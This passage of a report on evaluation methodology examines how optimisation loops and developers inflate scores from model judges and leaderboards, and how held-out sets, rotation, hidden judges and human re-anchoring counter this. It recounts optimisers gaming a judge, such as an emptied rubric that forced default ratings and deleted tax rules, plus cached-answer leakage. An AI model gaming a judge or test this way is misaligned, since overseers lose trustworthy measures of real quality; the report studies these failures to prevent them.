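A second loop optimised the prompt of the judge for the code suite. It scored each candidate prompt by the average error of the judge's ratings against reference ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, and the program that read them filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate kept the change.

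Rating every program 3 can give a lower average error than using a judge's ratings, because 3 is in the middle of the scale and so never far from the reference rating. Suppose the reference ratings for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, while rating all three programs 3 gives an average error of 0.67.

The third case began with a wrong label. The software that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation, so it labelled one agreement "compliant" although its mandatory tax clauses were missing. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the agent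 worse.

Only the stock sentences exploited a weakness in the judge. The empty prompt won because of a default in the scoring program, and the tax rules disappeared because of a wrong label, so a better judge would not have prevented either.

The loop on the largest suite, which had 100 cases, went better than some others. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This suggests that the new prompt did more than fit the cases used to write it, though 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. The same kind of judge graded both groups, so the result doesn't rule out score inflation by the judge.

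Wahi is the sole author, and outsiders can't reproduce the results because the systems are private. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, every pass rate comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. Wahi also recorded failures as they came up instead of searching for them systematically. The study is good evidence that these failures happen in practice, but it can't show how common they are.

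### Six attempts to fix a judge

The code judge was too lenient. It gave a robustness score of 4 out of 5 to a service that kept using up memory until it crashed, while a human expert gave the same service a 1. It also gave a 4 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the library's error handling as defensive. Wahi tried to correct the judge by changing its prompt, and compared its ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories.

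| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches, out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
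| 6 | Reasoning before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions achieved almost nothing. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and only required the judge to write its reasoning before its score. A language model writes its answer in order, so a score that comes first can't draw on reasoning that comes later. The change produced five more exact matches than round 5, whereas rerunning an unchanged suite usually changed the result by at most one case. But it produced only three more than the original rubric, so other developers should test it on their own judges before relying on it.

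Wahi had also tuned the judge on a small subset, where it matched the human ratings 80% of the time, compared with 51.9% on the full set. Wahi gives the subset's size as 15 directories in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15, the judge matched the human ratings on 12 of those and on 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Some of this drop is probably overfitting, but the labels also came from different sources. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate them rated the rest. So the 80% measures agreement with people, while the 51.9% mostly measures agreement with another model. The same problem affects the six rounds in the table.

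### One agent, three gates

Wahi's cases don't show what would have happened with a different gate. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, after seeing an agent work on a consumer website for six weeks. That agent judged its own progress by whether it had produced new analysis. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero.

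In the experiment, an agent edited a website's landing page and signup process to attract more signups. A simulator calculated signups from four features of the site: a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not reach the simulator. It made six changes per run, and a gate accepted or rejected each one. Park and Choi compared three gates, with three runs each:

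- The self-report gate accepted a change if the agent said it was an improvement.
- The judge gate used a stronger model, which read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to reject by default and warned that decorative additions could reduce signups.
- The measured gate accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The site began with an average of 33.3 signups. The table combines the 18 changes made under each gate and gives average signups per run.

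| Gate | Helpful changes accepted | Other changes accepted | Peak signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 5 of 8 | 4 of 10 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 8 | 0 of 10 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The self-report gate accepted every change because the agent described each one as an improvement, and 56% of them did not help. The judge was more selective, but 44% of the changes it accepted lowered signups. By definition, the measured gate accepted no such changes, and its final result equals its peak.

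In one self-report run, the agent's first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, raising signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added testimonials and other common marketing features. The gate accepted these too, but signups fell to 91. Once the agent had made the obvious improvements, its proposals still sounded sensible but no longer worked.

The judge struggled because nothing in the files showed how visitors would respond. Park and Choi checked this with a second task, where success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words. On this task, the same judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while half the changes the self-report gate accepted were unhelpful. A stronger judge can therefore help, but only when it can see the evidence it needs.

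The final average was still 110.0 when the measured gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected" instead of the exact number of signups after each change. This suggests that the gate's success did not depend on the agent seeing those counts, though with three runs per version, the test may have missed a small effect.

This is a pilot study with one agent model, and the size of the differences depends on how Park and Choi built the simulator. They also broadened their main measure to include harmful changes, because the measure they had originally planned counted only accepted changes with exactly no effect and would have given all three gates a rate of zero. The simulator also favoured the measured gate more than a real test would, because it used the same simulated visitors throughout each run. Real signups vary by chance, so a gate that accepts any rise would let some useless changes through.

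A measured outcome can also be the wrong target. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated signups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts, and many website owners would agree.

### Llama 4 and the human-voted leaderboard

Developers still have an incentive to optimise for the judges' preferences when the judges are people. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked highly on Chatbot Arena, the voting site described earlier, but the version there was not the one Meta had released to the public. LMArena, which runs the site, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

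LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Model judges often over-reward length and heavy formatting, as earlier sections described. AiNews reports that when LMArena tested the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

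Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before launching Llama 4. A company could test many variants, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models also appear on the site.

They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

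LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. Both copies had margins of roughly 21 points, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average.

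The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage gained by the best of several variants, and put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed, and estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

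These estimates measure different things. Singh and colleagues' variants differed in true quality, so part of the winner's advantage was real. *Feedback on Figure 7*, which sets out the technical objection, describes a simulation of identical submissions, where any advantage is luck. LMArena is right that choosing a better variant is a legitimate use of the site, but testing many variants still gives a company an advantage over those that test one.

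LMArena also argued that new votes quickly remove the luck from a rating. New votes do dilute it, but if a rating combines 3,000 votes from a lucky test with 3,000 new ones, about half of the luck remains. New votes also can't correct the rating of a model that Meta had tuned to please voters, because new voters are likely to have similar tastes.

Access to the site's data may also raise scores. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the site's questions. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge and only 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show a similar gain in human votes. For developers who use model judges, the result still suggests that a candidate can improve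 greatly on one judge's benchmark without improving much elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal, but it did change its rules. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, a policy that LMArena (2025) published in May marked its model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Since September 2025, the site, now called Arena, has put a "preliminary" label on any model first tested anonymously, until it has enough new votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

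Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the Llama 4 problem more directly. A company that gives the public early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and still allows private variants.

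### Designing a safer gate

These cases support the advice to use one judge to select a candidate and another to report its score. In Wahi's compliance loop, the stock sentences looked like a large improvement when measured only by the judge's score. Park and Choi could measure the damage under each gate because a separate monitor recorded signups without influencing which changes the gate accepted.

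Arena now offers a version of this separation with AutoEval, which launched in July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of human votes to score new models on their first day, and human votes later update the score. Arena suggests using it to shortlist candidates before testing them with people. On models released after April 2026, its rankings correlated at more than 0.98 with those from human votes. Developers probably hadn't used AutoEval to select many of these models, so the agreement could weaken once they do. The reward model may also share the voters' preference for long, formatted answers, since it was trained on their votes.

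Another safeguard is a mechanical check that a judge cannot overrule. In Wahi's later system, a program first checks that a proposed change adds no more than one example and normally makes no more than two edits to the instructions. It also checks that the change doesn't tell the agent to use tools it shouldn't, and that the new prompt still asks for output in the correct format, which is meant to stop changes like the empty prompt. A judge reviews the wording only after these checks pass. If the judge approves the change, the system runs the test cases again and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

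Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty rounds. In six of them, both the program and the judge had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge couldn't predict the effect of these changes from reading them, much like the judge in Park and Choi's experiment.

The total of 13 probably overstates what the checks achieved. It includes the empty prompt, which Wahi elsewhere says a person caught. Two other rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the program did. Mechanical checks are still worth having because they take almost no compute. In one run, proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases used about 45 million. The checks would not have stopped the stock sentences, which were a permitted edit, or corrected the wrong tax label.

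Wahi's last safeguard is a planted item that no honest system can pass. The idea came by accident from a contract suite in which one of the 47 cases required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. An honest agent could therefore score at most 46 out of 47, or 97.9%. Some early runs still scored 100% because the agents had access to cached answers, and their scores on six suites were 11 to 65 points higher than in clean runs.

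A planted item takes little effort to write, and it can reveal leaked answers even if the developer doesn't know how they leaked. The developer should leave it out of the reported score and investigate whenever a candidate passes it. It won't detect an agent that copies other answers but fails the planted item, or a candidate that earns a higher score by matching the judge's preferences.

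## What can held-out sets and rotation detect or prevent?

As the first section explained, fresh items graded by the same judge expose luck on the selection set but not the judge's own errors. The hypothetical prompt there gained 12 points, of which 3 were real, 5 came from the judge and 4 from the selection items. A developer could check that gain in four ways:

| Items | Grader | Average gain | What the check reveals |
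|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Same judge | 12 | Only how much the score varies between runs |
| New | Same judge | 8 | Item-side inflation (12 − 8 = 4) |
| Old | Independent | 7 | Judge-side inflation (12 − 7 = 5) |
| New | Independent | 3 | The real gain |

The independent grade could come from a ground-truth check or people. The third row assumes that the old items favour the new prompt equally under both graders.

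### How a held-out set wears out

Items stay held out only while their results don't influence the candidates. If a developer runs an optimisation loop, checks the winner on 200 held-out items, dislikes the result and changes the optimiser's instructions before trying again, the held-out results are now shaping the candidates. After she has done this ten times and kept the best result, the 200 items have become a second selection set, even though no model ever saw them.

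The damage depends on whether she chose the candidates before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit for k candidates fixed in advance and n items:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For a 95% chance that every score is within 5 points of its true value, a held-out set needs 738 items for one candidate, 1,659 for 100 candidates and 2,119 for 1,000. The number of items needed grows slowly in this case because the largest error scales with √(log k / n), where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of items.

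This limit no longer holds when each new candidate depends on earlier scores, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test of n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. On average, the kept sets are right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The resulting answers score above 50% by an amount that grows with √(k/n), but they would be right only half the time on new questions. Going from 10 queries (requests for a score) to 1,000 multiplies this error by 10, compared with about 1.7 for candidates fixed in advance.

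Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe the same problem in terms of how much data is needed. If the reported scores are ordinary averages, the number of items needed can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive queries. Adding random noise to each score reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of queries, because the noise hides the small differences that the attack exploits. These are worst cases, and the Kaggle competitions described earlier were far from them.

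### The reusable holdout

The same group proposed a way to use a held-out set many times. In Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the developer can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
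2. If the two differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops returning scores.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a candidate scores 75% on the training set and 73% on the held-out set, the developer usually gets back 75% and learns only that the two scores are close. If another scores 80% and 70%, she gets back roughly 70%, and the budget falls by one.

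Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with random labels, where no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new items. Each item had 10,000 random features. An analyst picked 500 features that correlated with the labels in both a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 items each, then combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets. When the analyst could use the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 points.

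The guarantee assumes that the items are independent random draws from one source and that few candidates overfit. The second assumption fits prompt loops poorly. In Hu and Tang's 16-item loops, final scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy, so many queries would use up some of the budget. With the constants in the published theorem, the guarantee also needs about 1.4 million held-out items to keep 100 answers within 10 points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings that the formal guarantee does not cover.

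The method in *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) reveals even less. It returns only pass or fail, and the search stops after a few passes. A long run of failures reveals little about the held-out items. If at most one of 100 candidates can pass, there are only 101 possible sequences of results, so the results can steer the search in only 101 ways. A developer can therefore reject a very large number of bad candidates, whereas with Thresholdout each overfitted candidate uses up some of the budget. She would need a separate set to measure how good the accepted candidate is.

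### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where only the best score so far has to be accurate. A new entry changes the displayed score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 1 point and the best score is 70, an entry that scores 70.6 gets back 70. An entry that scores 72.3 gets back 72, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. With k entries and n test examples, the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so extra entries add far less error than on an ordinary leaderboard, where it grows with √(k/n).

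A second version sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the two entries. Blum and Hardt ran it on 1,785 real entries to a Kaggle contest, and the top ten barely changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder kept the bias small, while the bias of an ordinary leaderboard grew rapidly.

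The protection has limits. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found an attack that caused a large bias in the Ladder, then added noise to block the attack. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that tests many private variants could create a similar problem.

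Neither method is common in language-model evaluation, probably because eval sets are small and writing new items is simpler than managing a budget or a margin. Both methods also address only item-side inflation. The "true score" in these proofs is the average score the same grader would give over all possible items (J\* in the first section's notation), not the true quality Q. A judge that over-rewards bulleted lists will still do so even if the developer carefully limits access to its scores.

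### How many items a comparison needs

A developer comparing two versions should run both on the same held-out items. Items that both pass or both fail don't affect the difference, so the noise comes from those on which exactly one version passes. If these make up a share d of n items and the two versions are nearly equal,

standard error of the difference ≈ √(d/n)

The table assumes that the versions disagree on 20% of items. The last column gives the true gain, about 2.8 standard errors, that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

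| Held-out items | Standard error, in points | 95% margin, in points | Detectable gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | ±20 | 28 |
| 64 | 5.6 | ±11 | 16 |
| 256 | 2.8 | ±5.5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 4 |

The figure for 64 items is close to the typical error of the 64-item audit described earlier. Detecting a true gain of 3 points would take about 1,700 items. If the versions disagreed on 40% of items, for example because an agent's results vary from run to run, every figure in the last three columns would be about 1.4 times as large. Testing each version on a separate set of 64 items, with pass rates near 60%, would also raise the standard error from 5.6 points to 8.7.

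### Three ways to rotate

Set rotation replaces items before repeated use makes their scores unreliable. Replacing the whole set removes all the score inflation that built up from chance gains on the old items, but it makes old and new scores harder to compare because they come from entirely different items.

Rolling replacement changes a fraction of the items at a time. Suppose a candidate's score is 6 points too high because of luck on the items used to select it. If the developer replaces a random sixth of the original items each month, the score falls by about a point a month for six months, which the developer could mistake for a slow decline in quality. If the optimisation loop keeps running, it also selects for luck on whichever items are in use, which inflates scores again.

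The third option is to draw fresh items from live traffic, meaning recent user requests. These reflect what people currently ask, and no earlier candidate can have been fitted to them. But they rarely come with an answer key and may contain private information. The mix of requests also changes, so a surge in refund requests, for example, can move the score of an unchanged system. Comparing the old and new versions on the same requests largely removes this last problem.

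Hu and Tang's small experiment with new items every round suggested that more frequent rotation is not always better. Keeping the set fixed during a loop and replacing it before the next one is a reasonable compromise.

### Linking old and new scores

After a rotation, a lower score may mean that the new items are harder or that the old score was inflated. To separate the two, a developer can keep a few frozen reference systems, with fixed models and prompts that she never tuned on either set, and have the same judge grade them on both. In this hypothetical example, she uses three:

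| System | Old items | New items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference A | 60 | 56 | −4 |
| Reference B | 66 | 63 | −3 |
| Reference C | 72 | 67 | −5 |
| Average of references | 66 | 62 | −4 |
| Candidate | 78 | 71 | −7 |

The new items appear to be 4 points harder. Adding 4 to the candidate's new score gives 75 on the old scale. Its old score was 78, so the remaining 3-point gap is an estimate of item-side inflation.

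This estimate is noisy because the two sets contain different items. Suppose each set has 256 items, and the difference between the candidate's score and the references' average has a standard deviation of 40 points across items. The standard error of the 3-point estimate is then 40 × √(2/256), or about 3.5 points.

The adjustment also assumes that the new items are harder by the same amount for the candidate and the references. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the same subtraction to estimate how much a model has gained from seeing answers in its training data. They warn that a reference system much weaker than the candidate can overstate the gain, because its performance may not change with the questions. References of similar strength are therefore best, but they may not remain available. *Test of Time* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment on LiveCodeBench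 but could not use two of the original four models because their developers had retired them. Using models with downloadable weights avoids this risk.

The judge also has to stay fixed. If its developer updates it between the two sets, the change in the references' scores will reflect both the difference in difficulty and the change in grading. If the references' answers to the old items have been saved, the new judge can regrade them.

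### When new items mislead

New items lose their value if the answers leak to the candidate model, and even a partial leak can cause most of the possible score inflation. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give a 60% chance to an event that later happens. Under squared error, a common penalty for forecasts, it would score 0.4², or 0.16. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. Zhang and Stadie derive this result for any forecast that moves halfway towards the correct answer.

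The usual test for leakage compares scores on items from before and after the model's training cutoff, when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie showed that a drop between earlier and later items is weak evidence of leakage. They gave five leading models forecasting questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, and this legitimate knowledge produces the same pattern as leakage.

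Similar scores before and after a model's training cutoff don't prove that items are clean either. *Test of Time* had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems from after their cutoffs, but they showed no clear drop on the rewritten ones. The new wording may have made the old problems harder to recognise, or o4-mini may have evened out their difficulty.

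Having a model write the new items is the cheapest way to rotate an eval set. If that model belongs to the same family as the candidate or judge, the items may suit that family's tendencies and omit problems that its models rarely generate. A developer can check for this by mixing in items from people or another model family and comparing results by source.

New items can also be wrong. *USA* (2026), which studies the training of language agents, ran the official solutions to a set of 70 programming problems against the problems' tests, and 12 of the solutions failed. Without that check, the faulty problems would have caused correct programs to be scored as failures.

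### LiveBench and LiveCodeBench

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) draw questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis from recent competitions, news articles and datasets. They planned to replace an average of one-sixth of the questions each month, mainly the oldest and easiest, and to keep the newest private for a month. To limit the cost, they keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard, each of which answers about 200 questions a month. Every question has an objective answer, so LiveBench uses no model judge and its scores cannot be inflated by one. This requirement excludes open-ended work, such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii.

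After the first two updates, the rank correlation between successive versions was above 0.997. Most questions stayed the same, so a high correlation was likely. The first update added 90 questions, for a total of 1,000, and the second replaced 132. Average scores fell by about 1.2% among models present throughout. These models are the reference systems in the linking method, and the drop in their scores suggests that the questions became slightly harder, as White and colleagues intended.

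LiveBench had 18 tasks in 2024, while *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, used results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets. Raw scores from different years become harder to compare as the benchmark's content changes. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release fixes its own set of tasks, which makes comparisons fair within a release.

LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so that a developer can test a model using only problems published after its training cutoff. This restriction shrinks the sample. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) estimated that sample size alone moved scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points on 349 problems, and warned that newer models would have fewer problems left.

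That warning has proved correct. LiveCodeBench's sixth release contains 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, and was still the newest public set in July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. It has no unseen problems left for a model whose training data runs past April 2025, because rotation protects against leakage only while someone keeps adding new problems. Scores also have little room left to rise. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52%, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

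### Hiding the judge that decides

A held-out check has little effect if the loop can continue regardless of the result. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, November 2026) tested a framework called SealedLoop, in which a hidden judge decides whether to keep each retrained model. The experiments used robot arms and self-driving cars instead of language models, but the loop is the same. A model collects experience, retrains, and replaces its predecessor if a judge rates it higher.

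In SealedLoop, the system that produces new versions can use its own judge for training, but it cannot see a second, hidden judge, its data or its schedule. After each round, the hidden judge scores the old and new versions under the same conditions, one pair at a time. The developer keeps the new version only when a confidence interval for the gain lies entirely above zero, and rolls it back if the testing budget runs out first. In theory, the chance of keeping a version that is no better than the old one is at most 5% per decision.

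Huang and colleagues also measured where false gains came from, using three of the four checks in the table at the start of this section:

reported gain − hidden gain = (reported gain − true gain on the loop's data) + (true gain on the loop's data − hidden gain)

The first bracket is judge error, and the second is called the transfer gap. The transfer gap includes both item-side inflation and any real difference between the loop's conditions and the hidden ones.

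In the driving experiments, the models trained on data from three cities and the hidden judge tested them in Boston. Three loops that used their own learned judge each kept one version that was worse in Boston, while the hidden judge rejected all 15 versions it tested. A more accurate judge would not have solved the problem, because in control runs, even using the exact driving score on the loop's own data would have meant approving 8 of 15 versions that did worse in Boston. About 70% of the drop between the loop's data and Boston also appeared on new drives in the original cities, so most of it did not come from the change of city.

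The hidden test also detected real improvements. Huang and colleagues tried it on pairs of driving models they had already compared on all the Boston data, and it accepted 11 of the 12 changes that improved the score and none of the 59 that lowered it. In a loop designed to produce real gains, it raised the driving score from 0.638 to 0.674, compared with 0.649 under the loop's own judge. But an exact score on the loop's own data raised it further, to 0.689, because the gains in that loop carried over to Boston and the hidden test was inconclusive on many of the smaller ones. With the robot arms, the hidden judge and the loop's own judge produced similar final improvements in success rate, of 0.18 and 0.21.

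Hiding the data seems to have mattered more than which statistical test was used. In the main driving runs, a single reading of a small part of the Boston data led to the same decisions as the full procedure, with about an eighth of the computation. However, none of those runs contained a real gain, so a rule that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The grading in Huang and colleagues' simulated experiments is the hardest part to copy for language models. Their hidden judge used the simulator's own measure of success, which is a ground-truth check. A hidden language model would make its own errors. Hiding it prevents a candidate from training directly against those errors, but Zhou found that wrong answers trained to satisfy one judge also fooled judges that weren't used in training.

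## How does periodic human grading keep a judge's scores tied to quality?

On open-ended work, a developer can measure a judge's errors only by having people grade some of the same answers. Human re-anchoring means doing this at intervals, with newly generated answers each time, and using the results to correct the judge's score.

### Why agreement measured once goes out of date

A judge's agreement rate with people applies only to the kind of answers that both graded. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on answers from older, weaker models, using three base models and three training methods. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model to a competition mathematics problem. All nine judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training them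 on newer answers instead raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The newer models had not been trained against these judges. Optimising against a judge can change its error rates much more, as it did in Zhou's self-grading experiment.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Write FPR for its false-positive rate and TPR for its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it passes. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate gives

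true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges, using a sample of human grades to estimate the two error rates.

In an invented example, a judge passes 80% of a candidate's answers before optimisation and 88% afterwards:

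| | Before | After, with old error rates | After, with fresh error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Estimated true pass rate | 73% | 87% | 73% |

The gain disappears when the scores are corrected with fresh error rates. Using the old rates is worse than not correcting at all, because it turns an 8-point rise into one of more than 14 points. The formula divides any change in the pass rate by TPR − FPR, which was 0.55 before optimisation, so it magnifies false gains as well as real ones.

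### Correcting with a labelled sample

The prediction-powered estimate doesn't need separate error rates:

estimate = judge's mean grade on many answers + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on a labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 88% of 5,000 answers from the optimised candidate, and people grade a random 200 of them. The judge passes 176 of the 200 and people pass 146. The mean difference between the human and judge grades is −30/200, or −15 percentage points, so the estimated human pass rate for all 5,000 answers is 88 − 15, or 73%. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 10.

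The table shows the standard errors, in points, for the same example if people grade 200 random answers from each version and the judge grades enough answers to make its own sampling error negligible.

| Estimate | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Error-rate formula | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The error-rate formula gives a less precise estimate here than averaging the 200 human grades and ignoring the judge. After optimisation, TPR − FPR is only 0.26, so small errors in the estimated rates become large errors in the result. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for their correction to beat human grades alone. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the condition requires an accuracy of at least 85%, and more if the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges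 they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

After optimisation, the prediction-powered estimate did slightly worse than human grades alone because the judge's grades no longer predicted human grades well. A refined version gives the judge less weight in such cases, which in this example would lower the standard error from 3.2 to 2.9 points.

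The error-rate formula has one advantage over the prediction-powered estimate, which can be biased when the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the full set. The formula stays correct in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer can avoid the bias by labelling a random sample of each candidate's own answers, and these fresh labels also capture any change in the error rates.

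### Why one candidate's labels may not suit another

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every candidate would require fewer human grades, which are expensive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions whose known answers stood in for human grades. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's estimated accuracy minus Qwen2.5 7B's, in points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

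| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled the apparent gap. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was about 10 points too high.

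Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between the two models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a warning against sharing error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant, yet shared rates still made Qwen appear clearly ahead when it wasn't. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimation method and has a version that lets the judge's performance vary between kinds of output.

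### Causal Judge Evaluation

A cheaper approach is to reuse a correction but check it on each new system. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) start with a small set of trusted grades for one base system. They fit a rising curve that converts the judge's score into the expected trusted grade, optionally with the answer's length as a second input. For each new system, the developer then collects 50 to 200 trusted grades and tests whether the curve's average error is zero. If it is not, she refits the curve or does not report an absolute score for that system.

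The experiment used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems: a Llama model, a rerun of the same model, the model with a different prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, not people, provided the trusted grades. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap judge can imitate an expensive one.

Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals missed the reference value in all 50 repetitions. With calibration, about 95% of the intervals contained it when they also accounted for uncertainty in the curve. The typical error fell from 8.3 to 2.3 points out of 100. Rankings improved less because the raw scores already ordered most of these systems correctly. The share of pairs in the correct order rose from 91% to 94% when the curve included length.

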